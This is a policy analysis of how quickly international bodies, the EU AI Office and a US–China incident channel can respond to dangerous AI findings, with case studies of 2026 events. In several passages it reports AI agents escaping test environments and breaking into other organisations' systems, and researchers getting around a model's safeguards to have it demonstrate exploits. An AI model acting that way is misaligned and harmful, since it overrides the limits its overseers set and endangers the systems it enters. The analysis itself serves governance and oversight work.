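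Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that committed to the first round of reporting. Nineteen organisations submitted reports. For version 2.0, the OECD (2026) simplified the questions for small businesses and added material on AI agents. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. The list included OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google. By 2 October 2026, 31 organisations had published reports.

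The OECD invites organisations to update their reports once a year. At the combined average of one leading model every 26 days, about 14 appear between updates. The reports can show how a company usually manages risk, but a government would have to look elsewhere for a warning about a particular model.

### When the presidency changes

A new G7 president doesn't have to continue its predecessor's work. Italy and Canada both kept the Hiroshima process going, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers (2026) commended the revised reporting framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform". The leaders' summit ended nineteen days later, and Tanner and colleagues noted that the leaders' texts didn't mention the process.

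In the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, including those for the financial sector. They also asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information. That group consists of specialists from financial authorities, who are well placed to discuss a model that can break into banks but poorly placed to discuss one that helps people make biological weapons.

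Other subjects also compete for the leaders' attention. *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the Évian summit, predicted that the summit would concentrate on AI safety and international governance of AI. Digital matters made up 47% of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis in 2025, but a smaller share at Évian. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) attributes the fall largely to the high total number of commitments and to geopolitical and economic crises.

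The Hiroshima process survived this partly because the OECD has permanent staff who run the reporting framework whichever country holds the G7 presidency. In October the digital ministers again used the process as a basis for their talks. A G7 project without an organisation like the OECD to run it is more vulnerable. In 2025 Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry proposed a permanent secretariat and a "troika" of presidencies, according to the G7 Research Group (2026), but the G7 has neither.

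Whether the G7 sets up a high-level group on frontier AI safety now depends on the handover. At the October meeting, the host issued a chair's statement, which commits the other members less than a joint declaration does. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the statement listed four existing G7 groups with a role in the subject, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The ministers considered having the high-level group connect this work, including when a serious and fast-moving development affects several fields, but left it as an option.

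France had 72 days after the meeting to turn that option into a decision before the United States took over the presidency on 1 January 2027. The US government opposes global governance of AI at the UN, though it may be more open to working with a small group of allies. Bitter mentions reports after the Évian summit of a US-led coalition with a "trusted partner" programme for access to American models. The G7 could therefore spend more time under the American presidency on access to models than on how to respond to dangerous ones.

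Some members have acted without waiting for the rest. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts about a new international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 9 November, Canada and France, along with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, signed a declaration in support of a "Paris call". Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format.

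The declaration came 20 days after the G7 ministers' meeting. It did not need the agreement of all seven members, and five of them, including the United States, were not among the first signatories. American companies have signed it, although the US government has not.

### Statements within hours

In an emergency, the G7 can meet outside its regular schedule. Its leaders held a video call about Covid-19 on 16 March 2020, five days after the World Health Organization described the outbreak as a pandemic. They published a joint statement the same day and asked their finance ministers to coordinate every week. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the leaders met by video that day and issued a statement promising severe, coordinated sanctions.

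G7 foreign ministers can also act together at the start of a presidency. They spoke by telephone on 6 January 2026, two weeks before the sherpas' first meeting, and issued a joint statement on Iran on 14 January.

On 26 February 2022, the European Commission and six G7 countries announced that they would cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The EU's ban took effect on 12 March, 14 days after the announcement and 16 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Governments could act this quickly because they already had sanctions laws and only had to extend them to new targets.

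A test result would be harder to handle this way. Everyone could see the invasion, but only a developer and one government may know that a model has a dangerous capability. If that government told the others the same day, the leaders could still warn the public or ask a company to wait, all within hours of the finding. But a public warning about a software weakness could help attackers before defenders were ready, so the leaders might have good reason to keep the finding private.

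### How the OECD adopts a recommendation

Unlike the G7, the OECD has a founding treaty and a permanent staff. Its highest body is the Council, where every member country has a representative. Specialist committees prepare most texts. Once a committee agrees on a draft, it goes to the Council, which adopts recommendations by consensus. A member can abstain without blocking a text, but the text then does not apply to that member.

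An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but members are expected to do their best to follow it, and OECD staff report on whether they do. The Council can adopt binding decisions under the same rule, but it chose a recommendation for AI.

The OECD AI Principles took about a year, most of which went into preparing a text that every member could accept. In May 2018 the digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee finished the draft on 15 March 2019. The Council adopted it 68 days later, on 22 May, when ministers were in Paris for their annual meeting.

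The OECD took longer to start revising the principles. Its Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023. It did not have to wait for the yearly ministerial meeting to do this, because it can also act when only the ambassadors are present. The Council revised the wider text on 3 May 2024, almost five years after the original and 17 months after the release of ChatGPT. Among other changes, it asked for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

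The OECD also addressed AI incidents in stages, opening its AI Incidents Monitor in November 2023, publishing definitions of incidents and hazards in May 2024, and releasing a common reporting framework in February 2025. The media reported an average of 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Some of that rise may reflect greater press interest in AI.

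### The AI summits and their scientific report

The AI summits have no treaty or permanent membership. A different country hosts each one and chooses its theme.

| Summit | Opening day | Days since the previous summit |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1 November 2023 | – |
| Seoul, South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 202 |
| Paris, France | 10 February 2025 | 265 |
| New Delhi, India | 16 February 2026 | 371 |

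The gap between AI summits has grown each time. A finding that emerged between the Paris and New Delhi summits would, on average, have come about six months before the next summit. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro during the New Delhi summit.

The subject of the summits has also widened. At Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration mainly about the risks of frontier AI. The Paris summit focused more on investment and public benefit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety in poorer countries to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

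The Seoul summit came closest to changing what developers do. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities, before the Paris summit 265 days later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The Seoul summit did not prompt all of these frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023, but the promise set a deadline for companies that had none.

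The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, almost 15 months after the summit. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations give technical feedback on the report, but the writers have full discretion over its content and do not have to negotiate each sentence with governments. But no government is committed to the findings, and the writers make no specific policy recommendations.

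Important changes were arriving too quickly for a yearly report, so Bengio and his colleagues added two shorter updates in October and November 2025. In the second full report, published on 3 February 2026, they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. A minister who relied on the first report throughout 2025 would have ended the year with an estimate about a third of the true figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the second report appeared.

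The updates reduced the longest gap between publications from about 12 months to less than nine. They can help officials prepare for a type of risk, but their writers rely mainly on existing research and have no emergency role when testers find a problem. The countries listed as nominating experts for the second edition include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

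### A technical standard and a new organisation

International standards take longer still. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies, which comment and vote on successive drafts. Their standard on managing AI risk took four to five years. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, considered this far too long. At the recent pace, the three leading companies would release 56 to 70 models in that time.

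A standard of this kind may stay useful for longer than that comparison implies, because it sets out how an organisation should identify and treat risks, and much of that advice still applies when a new model comes out. A standard that specified particular hacking tests would need replacing far sooner. In October, the G7 digital ministers nevertheless named ISO and IEC as bodies whose work they could use, so any quick G7 response on testing may rely partly on documents that took years to write.

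China has shown how quickly a sponsor can form a new organisation from willing states. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. At the next year's conference, held on 17–20 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. That took slightly less than a year, about as long as the UN needed to settle the terms of its scientific panel and dialogue.

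The organisation's stated purpose is to help countries cooperate on innovation, and Chinese officials present it as a way to narrow the gap in AI capability. Participants in a Brookings discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, observed that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw the organisation more as an exercise in appearances than as a source of clear commitments. Even if that view is too harsh, a signed founding agreement does not give the organisation access to unreleased models or authority over their developers. It could eventually help spread warnings and defences among its members, some of which may rely on Chinese open-weight models.

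### From a statement to a change at a developer

The times in the table below start from different points, such as the date of a crisis or the proposal for a standards project. They differ by enough that they can still be compared.

| Result | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | G7 on the invasion of Ukraine | Same day |
| Voluntary code | Hiroshima code of conduct | 163 days |
| Voluntary principles | OECD AI Principles | About 12 months |
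| First company reports on a voluntary code | Hiroshima reporting framework | About 23 months |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC AI risk management | 4 to 5 years |
| Binding order to a frontier developer | None from these bodies | – |

The reports led companies to publish information in a form that outsiders could compare. It is much harder to establish whether the Hiroshima code led any company to test a model for longer or hold one back, since a developer may sign a code because it already complies with it.

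The US government acted far faster than these international bodies on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. According to Bitter, Anthropic shut both models down worldwide without advance notice. The G7 summit opened three days later, and on its last day the leaders discussed access to frontier models with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the other six countries had played no part in the US order, which cut off their own users.

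International texts can still gain legal force through national or European law. For example, the EU based its legal definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's. This helps keep laws consistent, but it adds the time a legislature needs to the time the OECD has already taken.

The sanctions of 2022 are a more promising precedent for responding to a dangerous-capability finding. G7 governments could agree in a call on what each will do under its existing laws, then act at home. This would work best for a closed American model, because the US government has the most influence over the developer and is a G7 member. If the developer were Chinese, G7 governments could restrict the model's use in their markets but could not delay its release.

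## The EU AI Office, AI institutes and the US–China incident channel

The EU AI Office, the network of national AI institutes and the US–China incident channel can all act without a new negotiation among many states. Only the AI Office can have a model taken off the market, and it could lawfully do so within days. But four months after its enforcement powers began, it had only asked companies for information.

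| | EU AI Office | Network of AI institutes | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Company reports, complaints, alerts from its scientific panel | Test methods and results that members choose to share | Warnings of serious incidents |
| Who decides | European Commission | Each institute for itself | Each government for itself |
| What it can order | Information, access to a model, and its restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Nothing | Nothing |

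### From an alert to a recall in the EU

The European Commission formally adopts the AI Office's binding decisions. The main powers are in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* of the AI Act, and the Commission publishes their current text.

Under Article 90, the EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. The panel has up to 60 independent experts and is separate from the UN panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members to approve an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act.

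The panel's experts have no standing access to unreleased models. If a third of them agree, they can ask the Commission to get information from a developer, but the office may take two weeks to consider the request, and the developer then needs time to answer. The panel is therefore more likely to warn about a model already released than about a confidential test result.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and answers from a developer. It sets the deadline itself and doesn't need to wait for an alert.

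Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model with its own staff or outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the developer's employees have. The developer may also have to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's work. CAISI and AISI have no comparable right.

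Before an evaluation, the office must consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That is a gap of at least 103 days. Article 92 requires a consultation but not a meeting, so the office could presumably ask the members in writing.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It can request restriction, withdrawal or recall without an evaluation, as long as the step is "necessary and appropriate". A developer could still challenge a poorly supported withdrawal in the EU courts, which gives the Commission a reason to evaluate the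 model first.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for these measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The shortest lawful path

The Commission's fastest route is an interim measure, which can keep a model off the market and can be ordered before formal proceedings open. The July 2026 regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allows this in urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

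The Commission also needs a "prima facie" finding, meaning evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, but a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. A developer that found the danger, reported it and built adequate safeguards may have complied.

For other measures, developers have the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. They normally get at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

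The table estimates how long three routes take, starting on the day the Commission or its panel learns of a finding. The law gives the office at most two weeks to process an alert and the developer at least 10 working days. The other numbers are assumptions, and the evaluation follows the 14-day testing schedule used earlier.

| Step | Interim measure | Withdrawal with a hearing | Every step in turn |
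|---|---|---|---|
| Panel votes on an alert | – | – | 3 days |
| Office processes the alert | – | – | 14 days |
| Developer answers questions | – | – | 14 days |
| Evaluation | – | – | 14 days |
| Commission drafts and adopts the decision | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Developer's right to respond | Afterwards | 15 days | 15 days |
| Total | 2 days | 17 days | 62 days |

If testers confirm a finding on day 14 of a 30-day testing window and tell the Commission at once, an interim measure would come into force two weeks before the release, and a withdrawal with a hearing would come one day after the release. Completing every step would take until 46 days after the release, too late to prevent it but within the two months that open-weight models need to catch up in a fast case.

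These estimates depend on the office getting early notice. If it learns of a finding only from the Model Report on release day, even the two-day route would end after the release. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, but a withdrawal does not have to wait for a fine.

Even a fast European order would apply only to the EU market, so customers elsewhere could keep using the model unless the developer withdrew it worldwide. Recalling an open-weight model could stop only further official distribution in Europe.

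### What the AI Office has done so far

The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days later. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that the requests had gone to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

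The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In its first requests to developers of advanced models, the Commission asked, among other things, whether they run the models in environments the models cannot break out of. In November it pressed the two companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

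Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By 6 December, the office had held its powers for 126 days with no known evaluation, restriction or recall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released five leading models in that time.

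Part of the delay may be legal caution. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers told reporters that this puts testing outside the office's authority. People familiar with the case, however, told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to act on any company's model while the company is still testing it, which is when an order could prevent a release.

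The office's evaluation unit is also small, with 36 people a few days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is enough to examine a few models closely, but the unit would have to choose between models if several were released close together, as four were in late 2025.

In an open letter, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with every further step the law allows, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

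### The network of AI institutes

The founding members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a founding member. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

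The members have run joint tests mainly to learn how to test, rather than to judge whether a new model is safe. Two institutes can get different results from the same model on the same task if they phrase the instructions differently, allow a different number of attempts or connect different tools. In the first exercise, experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages. The second compared how well safeguards worked in ten languages. The third examined AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

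The network presented its first results in November 2024, published a second report more than six months later, in June 2025, and published a third in July. The work itself may have taken less time and partly overlapped. Meta had released Llama 3.1 about four months before the network presented its first results. Open-weight models need about four months to match a dangerous capability at the closed frontier, so a joint exercise like this would be too slow to serve as a warning.

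Joint testing could still make a later warning faster. In the 14-day schedule, testers spend three days connecting the model to their tasks and tools. An institute that had already practised the same test with its partners could skip much of that work when checking another institute's finding. Governments might also trust the finding sooner if a second institute had reproduced it.

An institute's agreement with the developer mostly determines whether it may share a finding about an unreleased model. Under the network's 2024 mission statement, members may exchange results from their own evaluations where appropriate, but they have no duty to do so, and confidentiality terms and rules on classified information still apply. In 2024, the US and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and they published their report on the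 Claude model 28 days after its release. The developers had given both institutes access. Network membership alone would not have entitled other members, such as Japan or Kenya, to take part.

Governments can also interrupt the exchange. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI, AISI's membership of the same network gave it no right to object. The network has no power to stop a release, and even an institute that receives a serious finding in time can only pass it to its own government or ask the developer to wait.

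### The US–China incident channel

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the proposal on 20 September 2026, after a weekend of talks with Chinese officials. Under it, the two governments would start a dialogue on AI and notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The subject came up alongside trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on economic issues.

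President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, five days after Bessent's remarks, and China confirmed it the next day. The two governments, which already had a summit planned, agreed only that a channel should exist, but they did so faster than the G7 usually arranges a ministers' meeting.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which differ slightly. The American statement promises a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November". Neither statement explains which events require a warning.

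On 10 November, Bessent again described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that a week later the governments still had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what the recipient of a warning should do. They have not announced a deadline for replies either.

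Three cases show how much depends on the missing definition:

- A tester finds that an unreleased American model can break into water utilities. Nothing has happened yet, so this may not be an "incident", even though a warning at this stage would be the most useful.
- In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were not open to the public, during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, the case would probably fit the channel's purpose, but no published threshold makes a warning compulsory.
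- In the spring, US forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot's error in an intelligence report suggested that it carried material for nuclear weapons. Here the danger came from people relying on a wrong answer, and no model had broken into anything.

Neither government can use the channel to pass on a warning it has not received, either. Suppose an AI agent in an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese power company, and its developer takes five days to disclose its part, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face announced its breach. Chinese officials could spend those five days wondering whether the United States had attacked them. Even if an official in Washington answered the phone at once, they could say only that the government was looking into it.

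After a warning arrives, each government has to act under its own laws. The United States could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic's models in June, and China could restrict a Chinese company's service. Neither can order the other's developers to stop. If a capability is about to spread, a warning could still give the other side time to protect its networks, and sending it would not require any third country's consent.

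### Using the channel before a crisis

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency. A phone line saves little time if the officials on it have never spoken to each other, do not know what the other side considers normal, and need their leaders' permission to reply. In regular exchanges, they could practise on minor incidents, agree on a few basic facts every warning should contain, and learn how long an answer usually takes.

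In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line between them worked. Practice in using such a line makes an answer more likely but cannot guarantee one, since a government may stay silent to show its anger.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, but notes that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. Without such criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

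Using the channel routinely also carries a risk. A warning can reveal what a model can do, which networks it entered and how well its developer monitors it, and the recipient might use that information for its own attacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that. The two governments could practice with incidents that companies have already made public, such as the Hugging Face breach, because neither would have to disclose a secret.

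The November dialogue was supposed to be an early step towards such a habit. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and as of early December there is no known confirmation that the dialogue took place.

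## How institutions reacted to three events in 2026

In June 2026 the United States took about a day to get two Anthropic models withdrawn, after a report that users could get around the safeguards on one of them. International bodies took between a few days and ten weeks to discuss that year's most prominent AI events, often at meetings already planned. No international body is known to have imposed anything on a developer, apart from the European Commission's formal requests for information.

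### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK's AISI tested the model independently and confirmed that it was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before other developers built similar models.

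US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks on the day of the announcement. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Officials arranged the meeting at short notice, but many executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. Anthropic had also discussed the model's abilities with US officials before the announcement, so counting from 7 April understates how long the government had to prepare.

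The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks three days later. The same day, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had worked out what to do.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, was the first international body known to have discussed the model. Its representatives discussed it on 15 April, eight days after the announcement, according to Claims Journal. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said the board would collect information from its members and share it. He saw no immediate attack or crisis.

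By luck, finance ministers and central bankers were already due in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported that until just over a week earlier, most of them had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Anthropic's announcement changed what they talked about. If it had come in early May, the next such gathering would have been about five months away, although the FSB could have arranged a call.

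Many of the officials in Washington could not judge how serious the threat was. Some European regulators and bank executives said they knew little about it because they had not been able to test the model. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think there was a governance framework for such cases. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was still considering the right answer. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and heads the Bank of England, described a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which regulators may miss the target if they write rules too early and may lose control if they wait.

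News of a briefing by Anthropic for the FSB appeared on 18 May, 41 days after the company announced Mythos Preview. The FSB was still gathering information about that model, and OpenAI was already selling a comparable one. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Adrian and colleagues describe as broadly similar, within about ten days of Mythos Preview, but offered it only to approved security organisations. On 24 April it released GPT-5.5, the other model with an unusually large jump in AISI's tests, to outside developers.

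The European Commission was trying to get access during the same weeks. On 11 May a spokesman said OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5-Cyber, while the Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic (Sharecast News, 2026). On 1 June, 55 days after the announcement, the Commission confirmed it had held productive meetings about possible future access for EU bodies (Reuters, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*, 2026). The AI Office could not enforce the AI Act until August, so the Commission depended on Anthropic's cooperation for the four months after the announcement.

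In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that Glasswing was at first open only to participants in the United States. Banks in other countries use much of the same software as American banks, but they could not use the model to look for flaws in that software.

The IMF published its note in June, between 55 and 84 days after the announcement. It gives the views of its five authors, not the IMF's board, and is not binding. Adrian and colleagues argue that AI threatens financial stability more through the scale of attacks than through new kinds of attack. Many banks rely on the same operating systems and cloud companies, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them at once. They recommend designing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, practising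 recovery, and using AI for defence. They also warn that institutions in poorer countries may install security fixes late even when software makers distribute them promptly.

Much of the FSB's relevant work began before Mythos Preview. In November 2024, 17 months before Anthropic's announcement, the board named cyber risk as one of four ways AI could endanger the financial system. Its 2026 programme includes reviews of how well national frameworks protect against cyberattacks, and updated principles for those frameworks. Through this work, the board had staff and contacts who understood the subject, but it had no test results of its own.

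The G7's digital ministers next met on 29 May, 52 days after the announcement. At the Évian summit on 17 June, 71 days after it, G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to study frontier AI. The next UN meeting devoted to AI, the Global Dialogue, opened 90 days after the announcement. None of these meetings was an emergency session.

By then, the US government had moved from holding meetings to taking action. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after 56 days. Under that order, the Treasury launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July, after 98 days. It checks reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and speeds up the distribution of fixes, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

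Anthropic's decision to withhold the model gave everyone else this time. Its first public model of the same class, Fable 5, came out 63 days after the announcement and had strong safeguards against misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that AISI judged comparable to Mythos 5, became available for download on 4 November, 211 days after the announcement. Gold Eagle started 113 days before anyone could run such a model without a developer monitoring its use. An open-weight model may have matched the weaker Mythos Preview earlier, which would shorten that lead.

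It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the alarm. Reuters wrote on 1 June that the early fears about Mythos seemed overstated. The fears may have been exaggerated from the start, or the repairs made through Glasswing may have prevented attacks that would have confirmed them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same underlying model powers Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to a person close to the company, Anthropic had told the US government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That article and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) together trace what came next almost hour by hour.

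| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around the model's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control order |
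| About 10 pm | Users lose access |

Notice, discussion, decision and implementation took about 24 hours in total, with less than five hours between the order and the shutdown. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on 13 June that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

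#### Legal basis

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to American companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. The department can act quickly this way because it does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone first.

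Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

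The department had never used these powers in this way. Earlier controls on AI covered a model's weights, and this order covered the model itself. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that giving foreigners access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. The order also applied to foreigners of every nationality, although the regulation is about particular countries.

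An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. A government can act within a day by extending an existing power to a new kind of case, but a court may later rule that the power doesn't cover it.

#### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. It shut off Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, so the Glasswing partners lost a model they were using to defend their own systems.

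#### The disputed finding

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much this mattered.

Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, Amazon had found a gap in the safeguards but little new danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally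 ask when defending a system.

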